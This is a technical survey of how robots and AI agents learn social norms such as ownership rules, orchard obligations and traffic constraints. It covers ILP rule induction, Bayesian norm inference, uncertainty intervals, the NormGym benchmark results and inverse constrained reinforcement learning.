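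When someone forbids an action that the current rules allow, the program looks for a new rule. It starts with the widest one, such as "forbid pickUp" with no conditions, and adds conditions so that the rule still covers the newly forbidden object but as few allowed objects as possible. Suppose the robot has a rule against picking up Xuan's things, and someone stops it from picking up Jake's cup. If people have let it pick up only unowned objects, it can adopt "forbid pickUp if ownedBy any". It then drops the rule about Xuan, which the wider rule makes redundant.

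When someone allows an action that a rule forbids, the program looks for a narrower version of the rule that covers the allowed object but as few forbidden objects as possible, and subtracts it from the rule. Suppose Casey lets the robot pick up a red mug, and nobody has yet stopped it from picking up anything red. The program could then remove all red objects from the rule, so permission for one mug would exempt everybody's red things. If the program finds no good enough way to narrow the rule, it leaves the rule unchanged and records the mug as a single exception.

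When someone states a rule, the program may narrow it but never widens it. Tan and colleagues argue that people often leave out details, so "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "Don't touch my stuff while I'm using it", but almost never means "Don't touch people's stuff!" The program therefore adds conditions to a stated prohibition so that it doesn't cover objects people have already allowed. The robot needs further examples or a more general instruction to extend a rule about Casey's things to everybody's.

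### Revising a rule or a belief about the owner

A correction can also reveal who owns something. Suppose the robot knows not to throw away owned objects, but thinks a soda can probably belongs to nobody. If someone stops it from throwing the can away, the can may have an owner after all. The robot calculates the probability with Bayes' rule:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden).

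P(owned) is the probability before the correction that a particular person owns the object. The robot gets P(forbidden) by applying its current rules to the object, and P(forbidden | owned) by applying them again as if that person certainly owned it.

If Casey is the only possible owner, with a prior probability of 20%, the result is 1 × 0.2/0.2 = 1, so the robot becomes certain that the can is Casey's. If there are three possible owners, each with an independent prior of 20%, P(forbidden) is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, and each person's probability of owning the can rises to 41%. If the robot also has a rule against throwing away red things and the can is red, P(forbidden) is already 1. The correction then gives no evidence about the owner, so the probabilities stay at 20%.

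This calculation assumes that the robot's rules are complete. If Casey is the only candidate, the probability rises to 1 from any starting value, even 1%. If someone stopped the robot because the can was still full, the robot would conclude that Casey owned it.

The robot therefore has to decide whether a surprising correction calls for a new rule or a new belief about the owner. Tan and colleagues would have preferred to infer both together, but they had no principled way to set prior probabilities for the rules, so they used a threshold. If more than 10% of people's instructions conflict with the current rules, the robot learns new rules. Otherwise, it keeps its rules and updates its beliefs about owners.

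With this threshold, an experienced robot is slow to learn a new norm from examples. If the percentage covers all instructions so far, a robot whose rules fitted its first 10 instructions starts revising those rules after two conflicting instructions, while one whose rules fitted its first 100 starts after 12. Until then, the robot treats each conflict as evidence about who owns what. This would be a problem in a new building with different norms, though someone there could avoid it by stating the new rule directly.

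The prior probabilities come from a classifier that uses an object's position, its colour and how recently each person handled it. If someone has claimed the object, the claim replaces the classifier's estimate. The robot doesn't use the owners it inferred with Bayes' rule to train the classifier or learn rules, because it would be treating its own conclusions as new evidence.

### Twenty blocks and three owners

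Tan and colleagues tested the system in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three agents. Each agent owned five blocks, and the other five had no owner. The robot had to learn three rules: do not throw away owned blocks, do not pick up agent 2's blocks, and do not collect red blocks. In one condition it knew the owners for certain, and in the other it was 40% to 80% sure. The results are averages over 100 trials.

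| Share of permissions given | Accuracy, owners certain | F1, owners certain | Accuracy, owners uncertain | F1, owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.889 | 0.840 |
| Half | 0.945 | 0.875 | 0.842 | 0.724 |
| A quarter | 0.787 | 0.523 | 0.761 | 0.519 |
| No learning, everything allowed | 0.583 | 0 | 0.583 | 0 |

The F1 score falls much further than accuracy because it depends on finding the forbidden cases, which are a minority for two of the three actions. For example, only five blocks belong to agent 2. A rule that misses three of them and makes no other mistake is right about 17 of the 20 blocks, so its accuracy is 0.85, but its F1 score is only 0.57. The F1 score is the more useful measure here because every missed prohibition is a norm the robot would break.

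The top row doesn't measure transfer, since the robot had already heard the right answer for every block. The other rows include blocks it had heard nothing about. When ownership was certain, accuracy on those blocks was 0.89 after half the permissions and about 0.72 after a quarter, assuming the scores cover all 20 blocks and the rules were right about every block with a permission.

When ownership was certain and the robot had at least half the permissions, the rules it learned generally meant nearly the same thing as the true rules. With less information or more noise, the learned rules often differed considerably in meaning from the true ones. Each owner's blocks lay close together, so a rule about one part of the table could fit the examples as well as a rule about agent 2's blocks. The two rules would apply to different blocks once someone rearranged the table, but Tan and colleagues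 did not test this.

The robot also learned the same rules while clearing the table, with a correction after every mistake. It averaged 6.30 mistakes when collecting the blocks, compared with 8.75 for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. When throwing blocks away, it averaged 6.32 mistakes, compared with 15 for the other robot.

The second comparison is weaker than it looks, because a robot that always refused to act would have made only five mistakes. Wrongly refusing counted as a mistake, but the robot was allowed to throw away only the five unowned blocks. On the collecting task, always refusing would have caused 11.25 mistakes on average, so the learner did beat both simple policies there.

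The robot learned only as much about ownership as each task required. After the collecting task, its rules were 97.5% accurate, but its beliefs about owners were 34.4% accurate because the teacher had named an owner only for agent 2's blocks. A robot that went straight from collecting to throwing things away would start with a poor idea of whose things to protect.

### New objects and new users

In the Baxter demonstration, a user named Xuan asked the robot to clear a table, then said "No Baxter, that's mine!" to stop it from throwing away a red object. The robot finished clearing the table without touching the other red objects, which it correctly predicted were also Xuan's. A second user, Jake, then told it to throw away an object it believed was Xuan's. It refused and apologised. When Jake claimed sole ownership of the object and repeated the request, the robot obeyed. It still followed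 the rule about Xuan's things, but anyone could bypass that rule by lying about ownership.

In a third scenario, the robot learned from four examples not to pick up anything that belonged to someone, and then refused to pick up another of Xuan's objects. A rule that covered only Xuan's things would have led to the same refusal, so this doesn't show that the rule carried over to a new owner.

The experiments therefore show transfer to new objects, and the demonstration shows the robot applying a learned rule when a new user gives it orders. Neither shows transfer to new predicates, because the designers supplied the vocabulary. The system also cannot express norms that involve time, such as those about borrowing. It learns only about its own actions, so it cannot judge other agents' conduct. Tan and colleagues did not compare it with a reward learner.

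To apply even a correct rule, the robot needs to know who owns what. After learning the owners of half the blocks, Tan and colleagues' system predicted the owners of the other half with about 90% accuracy. Inferring owners from prohibitions did not improve that accuracy, because the teacher supplied owners along with permissions. Tan and colleagues say the inference works when the teacher gives only permissions, but they report no figures for that case.

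Later systems concentrate on identifying owners. *Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier methods confuse owners with borrowers. Its system gives a language model each person's role and the object's history of use, and asks a question when several owners remain plausible. In a simulated home with 34 objects and three people, it named exactly the right owners 98.8% of the time. *COOL* (2026) describes a robot that infers ownership from long-term observation, without labels or dialogue, and can adapt when an object changes owners. Both systems learn facts needed to apply an ownership rule, but not the rule itself.

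### Stating a rule instead of correcting a case

Some corrections include a reason, such as "Don't, that's Casey's!", but many don't. Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *Learning to Assemble Novel Structures with Unfamiliar Parts under Semantic Constraints*, tested how much hearing the general rule helps. In 30 simulated runs, agents assembled a series of 40 toy trucks while a teacher corrected them. Some parts fitted physically but broke a convention, such as "dump trucks have a dumper".

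One agent learned only the names of parts. Another also stored each correction as a specific case, such as not using a blue cabin of one type in a dump truck when a red one of another type was available. A third received the general rule and used it in planning. The third agent made fewer errors over the run, while storing cases gave no reliable advantage over learning only the names. All three recognised parts about equally well, so the improvement came from the rules.

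The case-storing agent did not generalise, so the experiment doesn't show that being told a rule is better than inferring one from examples, which is what Tan and colleagues' system does. Park and colleagues suggest using ILP to infer rules in future work. Their agent did learn new predicates, starting with no concepts for parts or trucks and acquiring them from the teacher's labels, definitions and demonstrations.

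A learner without that ability can't make sense of some corrections. In one experiment in *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (2023), the teacher stated half the rules only partially. The experiment used rules whose colours also came up in a fully stated correction, because otherwise the agent would not have known that the colour category existed.

People also change their minds. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) describes SocialBot, a dialogue agent that learns what information each person is willing to share. If someone forbids SocialBot from sharing their medical records and later allows it to share their prescriptions with their husband, its logic adds an exception. But if the broad prohibition comes after the narrow permission, the prohibition cancels the permission.

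Tan and colleagues' system would do the opposite. If Blake lets the robot use one pencil and later says "Don't touch my things", the robot tries to narrow the new rule so that it doesn't cover the pencil. Blake could have meant to include the pencil or to leave it out, and neither system requests clarification.

SocialBot answered correctly in all 1,536 artificial dialogues that its designers wrote. The designers also supplied the correct answers, so the result mainly confirms that the program follows its own logic. The test covered only one action (sharing preferences) and one person's norms at a time.

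The systems also differ in what they do by default when nobody has given any instructions, as is often the case in a new setting. SocialBot shares nothing until the person concerned permits it, whereas Tan and colleagues' robot will throw away anything until someone objects.

### Norms with uncertainty intervals

Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, attach an interval [α, β] to each norm and call the result a belief-theoretic norm. For "talking is permissible in the library", α is the strength of the evidence for the norm, and 1 − β is the strength of the evidence against it. A robot with no evidence has the interval [0, 1]. The interval [1, 1] means talking is certainly permissible, and [0, 0] means it certainly isn't. The centre of the interval shows whether the evidence favours the norm or counts against it, and a wide interval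 means there is little evidence.

Each new answer changes both ends:

α_new = p₁α + p₂a and β_new = p₁β + p₂b,

where [a, b] is the interval that the new answer supports, and the weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. If p₂ is 0.1, a clear "yes" changes [0, 1] to [0.1, 1]. A clear "no" then changes it to [0.09, 0.9]. With clear answers, the interval gets 10% narrower each time, whether or not people agree.

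Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, use a different update, called Dempster's rule. Each statement puts a weight of 0.9 on what it says (obligatory, optional or impermissible) and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. To combine statements, the rule multiplies their weights, discards contradictory combinations and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Applied to Olson and Forbus's example of five statements about eating on a bus, it gives these intervals for whether eating is permissible, meaning either optional or obligatory:

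| Statement | Interval afterwards |
|---|---|
| "You may eat on the bus." | [0.90, 1.00] |
| "You should not eat on the bus." | [0.47, 0.53] |
| "Do not eat on the bus." | [0.08, 0.09] |
| "You should eat on the bus." | [0.15, 0.16] |
| "You can eat on the bus." | [0.52, 0.52] |

The final interval is very narrow even though the speakers split three to two. Here too, a narrow interval indicates that there is plenty of evidence, not that the speakers agree.

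Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, used intervals with Pepper, a humanoid robot. They drove it to ten places on a university campus, two for each of five types of scene, such as libraries and kitchens. At each place, Pepper guessed the type of scene, and the experimenter confirmed or corrected it. The robot then asked up to three yes-or-no questions about whether it was allowed to, for example, talk quietly or walk around.

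A single answer set Pepper's interval to [1, 1] for "yes" or [0, 0] for "no". A "no" about talking quietly in one library, followed by a "yes" in another, gave [0, 0.5]. Ayub and Wagner give no formula for this update. Sarathy and colleagues' formula with equal weights would give [0.5, 0.5]. Some of Pepper's other intervals are [0.5, 1], presumably from a "yes" followed by a "no". If so, Pepper's belief depends on the order of the two answers. A wide interval here indicates conflicting answers rather than a lack of evidence.

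Pepper's intervals also show how well its norms carried over between places of the same type. Whenever it repeated a question in a second place of the same type, it got the opposite answer. Pepper could ask at most 30 questions, and it ended with intervals for 24 combinations of action and scene. Six of these reflect contradictory answers, so they needed at least two questions each. That left at most 18 questions for the other 18 combinations, so Pepper asked about each of those only once.

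One experimenter gave all the answers, drawing on earlier studies of norms, so the results don't measure how often norms differ between real libraries. But they show that "library" can be too coarse a condition for a rule. Ayub and Wagner left it to future work to have a robot act on the learned norms.

Mistaking one context for another causes a different problem. Sarathy and colleagues simulated two agents that moved from a library into a boardroom, learning from survey answers about each place. In the survey, 42% of people said talking was permissible in the library, and everyone said so for the boardroom. One agent always knew where it was and learned an interval of [0.27, 0.64] for the library. The other was unsure near the doorway, so it counted some boardroom evidence towards the library and learned [0.57, 0.78], a narrower interval that excludes the true figure of 0.42.

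Even a robot with perfect recognition would need to account for where it is, because many permissions apply only in some places. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues showed people pictures of everyday scenes and asked whether various actions were permissible there (*Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, 2017). People accepted 97% of the actions that others had listed for the same scene, but only 66% of those listed for different scenes. For the library, they accepted 43% of the actions listed for other scenes.

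## Agents that infer a group's obligations and prohibitions by watching

A newcomer who copies everyone else may never be corrected, and so has to infer from behaviour alone which of the group's habits are rules. Watching several people helps because they want different things. If they all pass up the same benefit, a shared rule explains this better than a coincidence of tastes. Oldenburg and Tan (2024) built a learner on this idea in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. Unlike the ownership robot from earlier work led by Tan, this learner receives no corrections.

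They tested it in a simulated orchard, adapted from DeepMind's Melting Pot collection of multi-agent games. Apples grow back faster where more apples surround them, and more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Agents can eat apples, pay each other in apples or clean the river. Each agent has a marked territory, and its appearance shows its role.

### Private desires and shared norms

Oldenburg and Tan start from a Markov game, which is an MDP with several agents who all act at each step. Each agent has its own reward function, which represents what that agent wants. The researchers add a set of possible norms that apply to everyone and call the result a norm-augmented Markov game. A norm is a function that takes an agent's history, meaning all the states and actions so far, and returns 1 if the agent has broken the norm and 0 otherwise.

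An agent in this game subtracts an expected penalty from its reward for each norm that a step would break. This is the penalty for a violation multiplied by the probability that the norm is in force. If an apple is worth 1 and the penalty for a violation is also 1, an agent that is 30% sure of a norm against taking the apple still expects to gain 0.7 by taking it. In practice, Oldenburg and Tan's agents simplify this by either obeying every norm they are at least 95% sure of or regularly drawing a random set of norms to obey, choosing likelier norms more often.

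The candidate norms take two forms.

| Form | Parts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | An action and a forbidden effect | Do not move into a cell if it holds apples and lies in someone else's territory |
| Obligation | A trigger, a required result and a deadline | If you are a cleaner and the river is more than 30% dirty, clean it within 20 steps |

The same obligation can be triggered more than once, so this form covers rules such as "whenever a guest asks for water, bring some", which Shah and colleagues' templates could not express.

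Agents plan in two modes. Normally they collect apples and avoid prohibited moves. When something triggers an obligation, they stop collecting and look for the quickest way to produce the required result, still avoiding prohibited moves. They handle multiple pending obligations in the order they arose.

### Using a planner to read other agents' actions

For each candidate norm, the learner calculates how probable the other agents' actions would be if they were following it. It uses the planner to compute a value Q for each action open to another agent, and assumes that the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^Q. Actions with higher values are therefore more likely, but the agent can still make mistakes.

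Suppose an agent next to an apple on someone else's land can take it or walk past, and nothing else affects the choice. Without a norm, taking the apple is worth 1 and walking past is worth 0, so the agent walks past with probability 1/(1 + e), or 0.27. With a norm against taking it, the penalty of 1 for violating the norm cancels the apple's value, and the probability of walking past rises to 0.5. Each time the learner sees an agent walk past, its odds that the norm is in force grow by a factor of about 1.86. The learner starts 5% sure of every norm and adopts a norm at 95%, so it needs ten such observations.

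The learner here compares the agents it watches with an agent that pursues its own interests. Kasenberg and Scheutz, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, instead compared demonstrators with an agent that acts at random, which gave little support to prohibitions that people rarely break by accident. In the orchard, a prohibition gains support quickly if breaking it would have benefited the agent. But the learner has to know what the others want, which it does in this case because an apple is worth 1 to every agent.

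Two shortcuts make the calculation manageable. The learner assumes that everyone else already knows the norms for certain, so it doesn't have to infer their beliefs as well. It also updates its belief in each norm separately, as if that norm were the only one in force, because 68 candidates give 2⁶⁸ possible sets of norms (about 300 billion billion), too many to consider.

### Most of the right norms, and many wrong ones

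In the main test, a learner joined three experienced agents who followed five norms. The learner considered 68 candidate norms, 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations. The table shows averages over 13 runs of 300 steps each. Recall is the share of the five norms that the learner adopted, and precision is the share of its adopted norms that were in force.

| Steps watched | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
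| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 |

By the end, the learner had typically adopted about four of the five norms, plus roughly nine other rules that nobody was following as norms. Its precision fell as it watched for longer.

Some of the false norms came from situations that the agents avoided for other reasons. For example, the learner concluded that agents must not move when the river is more than 55% dirty, but the river rarely got that dirty because agents kept cleaning it. This mistake is easy to make under Oldenburg and Tan's definitions, because a norm is in force if every agent complies with it often enough, whether or not anyone would object to a violation. The false norm does no harm while the river stays clean, but in an orchard with a dirtier river, an agent following it would stand still when the river most needed cleaning.

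Other false norms overlapped with true ones. Anyone who never takes apples from other agents' land also obeys eight narrower candidates, which forbid taking such an apple when fewer than N other apples are nearby, with N running from one to eight. A learner that considered the norms together could attribute the behaviour to the broad rule alone, but this one updates each norm separately and so credits the narrower rules too. Precision counts each of them as an error, although they change nothing for an agent that already obeys the broad rule. A precision of 0.32 therefore overstates how much the learner's behaviour would go wrong.

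The learner also missed a real obligation. The farmer was supposed to pay the cleaner in apples, but had to chase the cleaner around the orchard and often failed to pay. After 300 steps, the learner assigned only about a 40% probability to the obligation existing. Oldenburg and Tan think it mistook a norm that was hard to fulfil for one that was absent, and suggest that better learners should distinguish the two. SlimChance posed a similar problem, and scoring what the demonstrator tried to do helped there. The orchard learner already scores actions, so the farmer's chasing should count as evidence of the obligation, but evidently it was not weighted heavily enough.

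When the experienced agents followed the five norms, the group collected more apples in total and far fewer fields dried out than when there were no norms. The cleaning obligations seem to have produced most of the improvement, while the rule against picking apples in sparse areas had little effect.

### Three hundred steps against millions

Oldenburg and Tan contrast their learner's 300 steps with the millions that "model-free" methods need. A model-free learner finds out which actions earn reward by trying them, without a model of how the world works. The comparison is weak evidence about whether rules are easier to learn than rewards, because the two kinds of learner faced very different problems.

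The millions of steps come from *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020). The researchers put 24 agents in a field of berries of five colours. Berries ripened faster when more of them shared a colour, so everyone would gain by agreeing on one, but groups of agents preferred different colours. The agents' neural networks started with random settings and took in the world as pixels. The agents had to learn the rules of the game and even which berries they liked. They had no convention to observe, so they had to create one. Most runs lasted 10 million steps, a length Köster and colleagues call arbitrary.

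Oldenburg and Tan's learner was given a model of the orchard and each agent's goals, and it observed three agents who already followed the norms. It also started with a list of 68 candidate norms that included all five actual ones. Any of these advantages could account for much of the difference. The planning also takes more computation at each step, as Oldenburg and Tan acknowledge. A fairer test would give a reward learner the same model, observations and 68 candidate norms, and have it infer a penalty for breaking each one.

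*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes another model-free system, which learns from punishment. All agents see a record of who punished whom, and each uses it to train a classifier that predicts whether the group would disapprove of a given behaviour. The agents also have a built-in motive to punish what the group disapproves of. Shared norms emerged, and in two games they reduced free-riding. Like corrections, sanctions help show which habits are norms, and the orchard learner never gets that evidence.

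### Norms that die out and norms nobody needs

Oldenburg and Tan also tested whether norms would persist after the agents who first followed them died. Six agents, two in each role, had limited life spans, and a novice replaced each one that died. Three of the original agents knew the norms. The prohibition on picking apples in sparse areas persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations disappeared even when agents lived for 600.

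Novices had fewer chances to learn obligations, because these applied to particular roles. A young cleaner had only one older cleaner to learn from, whereas everyone could demonstrate a prohibition. The way agents handled uncertainty may also have contributed. They drew a new random set of norms to obey every 10 steps, so they could abandon an obligation partway through. If an agent is 80% sure of an obligation that takes 30 steps to fulfil, it keeps to it through all three draws only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Others then see the obligation fulfilled less often and become less sure of it. Obligations might have persisted if agents had finished what they started, so the result doesn't show that obligations are inherently harder to pass on.

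In a final experiment, three novices started with no existing norms to learn. Each tried out norms at random, and the others took its compliance as evidence of a norm. The novices converged on shared norms within 300 steps, but many of these were useless. "Do not move when the river is more than 55% dirty" seems to have appeared in 8 of the 13 runs, and "do not move while facing east" in 6. One of the most common norms, which required egalitarian agents to clean a dirty river, was useful.

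The model does not favour useful norms. Any norm can become stable, whatever it requires, if agents believe in it firmly enough and the violation cost is high enough. *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) cites this tendency to learn irrational norms as a reason for adding outside regulation, called "practice verification", to a similar model for medical settings.

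### How people infer norms

People also infer norms from a few observations. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, compared an earlier model of shared norms with the judgments of 200 people in the United States. In one story, Casey sees Bailey leave a tray on a restaurant table and either asks Bailey to return it or does not. In the other, someone drops paper in the street. Participants judged how likely it was that a norm existed and what each character wanted.

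Belief in the norm fell when a character broke it and rose again if the onlooker objected. Tan and Ong tried several models of how people might reason about this. They set each model's probabilities using other participants' answers, then measured how closely its conclusions correlated with people's judgments.

| Model | Trays | Littering |
|---|---|---|
| Norms affect actions directly and also shape desires | 0.944 | 0.934 |
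| Norms and desires affect actions separately | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect actions only by shaping desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

The first model had the highest average, but the tray story provides little evidence for it, because a model without norms did equally well there. Many participants were sure the norms existed before they saw anyone act, which made any increase in belief hard to detect.

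*A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms* (Duan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoided familiar norms by using groups of cartoon characters that crossed a screen either in a straight line or by jumping. Each of its three experiments had 32 participants. In the third, participants judged the probability of a straight-line norm to be 0.32 on average when a quarter of the characters they observed moved that way, 0.57 when half did, 0.75 when three quarters did and 0.85 when all did. The model in which norms and desires act separately fitted these judgments best. Duan and colleagues suggest that people had not had time to turn the new norms into desires.

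They also argue that people reason by Bayes' rule rather than just counting how many characters comply, though the evidence is thin. In their stricter comparison, the Bayesian model predicted judgments better than counting did, but its estimated effect was barely distinguishable from zero.

These participants drew an inference similar to the orchard learner's. No character objected to anything, yet when all four characters moved in a straight line, people were 85% sure that a norm required it. In the first experiment, they were on average more than 50% sure even when only one character moved in a straight line and the others stood still. The instructions may have encouraged this by telling participants that they would be judging group norms.

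### Hidden norms stated in words

A learner that writes its beliefs in ordinary language needs no list of candidate norms. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models can learn norms this way. A model joins five to nine other agents in a simulated café, where it has errands to run and a hidden norm applies. The 50 norms are arbitrary so that models can't rely on what they already know. Some restrict where agents may go ("leave only by the left door"). Others concern timing ("move only on even-numbered turns"), the shape of a queue, or who may use which seats.

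When someone breaks the norm, they briefly get a red cross that everyone can see. For 200 steps, the model acts, watches and updates a written hypothesis about the norm. The researchers then freeze that hypothesis and test the model on new errands, first in the café and then in one of nine other layouts, such as a bank or library. In every test, the shortest route breaks the norm. The model succeeds only if it finishes its errands without a violation.

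| Newcomer | Success in the café (%) | Success in new layouts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| Model-free learner, a million steps per norm | 12.7 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Conventional planner, given the norm | 100 | 100 |
| Best person for each norm | 88 | 88 |

The human figure covers 25 of the norms and uses the best result from about four people on each, so an average person would do worse. It mainly shows that people can solve the task.

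This directly tests transfer to new layouts, and the two strongest models lost only three or four percentage points. Most of their failures therefore came from never having learned the norm. Changes were larger for particular kinds of norm. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 69% to 44% on norms about where agents may go, and rose from 46% to 58% on norms about how and when to move. Each of these figures comes from fewer than 40 tests.

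The model-free learner did far worse in new layouts, but this doesn't show that rewards transfer worse than statements, because it learned how to act in one café and did not infer a reward function that could guide a new plan elsewhere. Even a version without penalties for violations or collisions finished every errand in the café but only about a quarter of them in new layouts. With penalties, the learners spent more than half their time in the café standing still.

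The AI models' stated beliefs improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after they saw someone else break it, and hardly at all after they saw others act without punishment. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed for 56 steps that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups, even though other agents made 173 moves that contradicted this belief and went unpunished. It dropped the belief only after being penalized itself. A Bayesian learner would have dropped it much sooner. Even if each of those moves were only 10% less likely under the supposed norm, 173 independent moves would cut the odds in its favour by a factor of about 80 million.

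The test's design may have added to this imbalance. The models' memory held only the last ten steps and a few earlier ones that included a violation, so older examples of unpunished behaviour were lost. The prompt also emphasised each model's own penalties. But with several other agents in the room, ten steps can still include dozens of contrary moves.

Written beliefs also showed over-learning, in the form of extra rules. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, classed 43% of the rules in Claude Opus 5's final statements as spurious and another 29% as repetitions of the task instructions. For a norm about queueing in a line that bends left, Opus 5 described the queue correctly but added an exit route and several no-go areas that nobody had enforced. The same judge scored how closely each belief matched the true norm. When 30 people checked a sample of those scores, they agreed with about 70% of them,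 but they saw the judge's score and reasons first, which may have swayed them.

Visible penalties helped models distinguish norms from habits. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six norms. Its performance fell on the other two, each of which closed a door, and for one of them it inferred a queueing rule from the pauses.

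Fine-tuning helped only modestly. The researchers trained a small model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Its success rate rose from zero to at most 13.7%, and it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

These results suggest that natural language lets a learner consider a wider range of norms but does not make it weigh evidence well. Norms stated in words are also less reliable to act on. The planner that had each norm as a formal condition never failed, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol failed about one time in ten even when it knew the norm.

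Oldenburg and Tan suggest that language models could supply the prior probabilities for a Bayesian norm learner, or translate written norms into formal ones. A language model might propose the norm "keep away from other groups", and the learner would reject it after observing a few dozen moves that violate it. Neither team tested this combination, which would still need predicates and detectors for "group" and "distance".

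## First-order rules for traffic and block building

In the orchard, there was evidence for a norm whenever agents passed up something they wanted. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which infers the constraints that experts obey, relies on the same kind of evidence. The learner works out how an agent with the experts' goal would behave without rules, finds something in that behaviour that experts never do, and forbids it. Then it repeats these steps.

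This loop alone produces a list of moves that are forbidden at one junction, such as "do not go east from cell (3, 2)", and the list is no use at another. Researchers have therefore combined the loop with inductive logic programming (ILP), the method that produced the ownership robot's rules, to turn such lists into general rules.

### Forbidding what experts never do

Suppose couriers always walk round a lawn that lies on the direct route to a door. One version of the loop works like this:

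1. **Train without constraints.** The agent learns to reach the door and usually walks straight across the lawn.
2. **Find a suspicious move.** Among the state-action pairs that no courier ever used, the learner picks the one its own agent uses most, such as stepping onto the lawn at the nearest point.
3. **Forbid it.** The learner removes that action from that state.
4. **Retrain and repeat.** The agent now steps onto the lawn one cell further along, so the learner forbids that too. This continues until the best remaining route goes round the lawn.

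The choice in step 2 has a probabilistic justification. The learner assumes that the probability of a run is proportional to e^R, where R is the run's total reward, and that runs with a forbidden move have zero probability. Forbidding a move therefore makes all the other runs more probable. If the move appears in a share m of the agent's runs and in none of n demonstrations, forbidding it multiplies the probability of the demonstrations by

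(1/(1 − m))ⁿ.

With ten demonstrations, this factor is about 165 for m = 0.4 but only 1.1 for m = 0.01, so the learner forbids the move with the largest m. The factor never falls below 1, so the loop has no natural stopping point. If it runs too long, it starts to forbid harmless moves that the experts happened not to make.

The loop may also learn something broader than the norm. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows in theory and in experiments that this kind of learning recovers all the states from which a violation is unavoidable, not just the violations themselves. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, so experts never drive that fast 30 metres from a wall, and the learned constraint forbids it. If ice halves the braking, the car needs 80 metres, so the learned constraint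 lets it get too close to the wall, even though the norm "do not hit the wall" has not changed.

### From a list of moves to a rule

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) adds an ILP step to each pass through the loop. The experts' moves are the positive examples, and the forbidden moves are the negative ones. The program ILASP searches for rules that allow every positive example and exclude every negative one. The learner then forbids everything the rules exclude, including moves that were not among the examples, and retrains its agent. The method doesn't require the task reward, because it gives the agent a reward of 1 for reaching any state where a demonstration ended.

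They first tried this on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves three disks between three pegs without ever placing a disk on a smaller one. An agent that doesn't know this restriction puts the middle disk on top of the smallest, which saves moves. From examples like this, the program learned one rule:

:- V1 < V2; on(V1, V2)

A rule with nothing before the ":-" describes something that must never happen. The disk numbers run from largest to smallest, so this rule forbids any arrangement with a larger disk V1 above a smaller disk V2. Because V1 and V2 are variables, this one line excludes 33 of the 60 ways to stack three disks on three pegs. It would also exclude about 239 million arrangements of ten disks, though Baert and colleagues tested only three disks.

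Their other experiments used a traffic simulator with two junctions, each on a 5×5 grid. One had two-way traffic and traffic lights, while the other had one-way traffic, and cars from the right had priority. At each step, a car could stay still or move in one of four directions.

For the junction with lights, the program learned 13 rules. One forbids being off the road, eight forbid turning off a road onto the verge, and four forbid entering the junction on red. Together they exclude 196 of the 250 combinations of position, light and action. Without ILP, each pass through the loop excludes only one more combination, plus any moves that lead to dead ends.

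Baert and colleagues then trained new agents by trial and error, giving them either no prior knowledge, the list of forbidden moves from the loop without ILP, or the learned rules. The table shows the probability that an agent broke at least one traffic rule, averaged over 400 agents.

| Prior knowledge | Lights, during training | Lights, after training | Priority, during training | Priority, after training |
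|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.036 | 0.13 | 0.0043 |
| List of forbidden moves | 0.25 | 0.011 | 0.09 | 0.0036 |
| Learned rules | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This comparison overstates the advantage of the rules, because the loop ran for the same number of passes with and without ILP. Only 36 of the 196 excluded combinations start from a cell on the road, and a car that stays on the road never encounters the other 160. With about 36 passes and enough demonstrations, the plain list could have covered every combination that mattered. ILP also took most of the running time, so learning the rules and then training an agent with them was no faster overall than training an agent without them.

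With few demonstrations, the rules were often too broad. For example, if the light was green in every recording, the program could learn the rule that a car must never be in front of a red light. The loop cannot undo such a mistake, because everything the rules exclude in one pass becomes a negative example in the next.

Each of these rules is checked against a single move, so none can depend on what happened earlier, unlike the rule about drying off before recharging. *ILCL* (2025) uses a similar loop to learn constraints in temporal logic.

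### Moving the rules to a new junction

To test transfer to a new layout, Baert and colleagues built a 7×7 road map that combined elements of the two junctions. They trained agents on this map with the rules from one junction, from both or from neither. The table again shows the probability of breaking a rule.

| Source of the agent's rules | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.220 | 0.024 |
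| Junction with lights | 0.018 | 0 |
| Junction with priority to the right | 0.004 | 0 |
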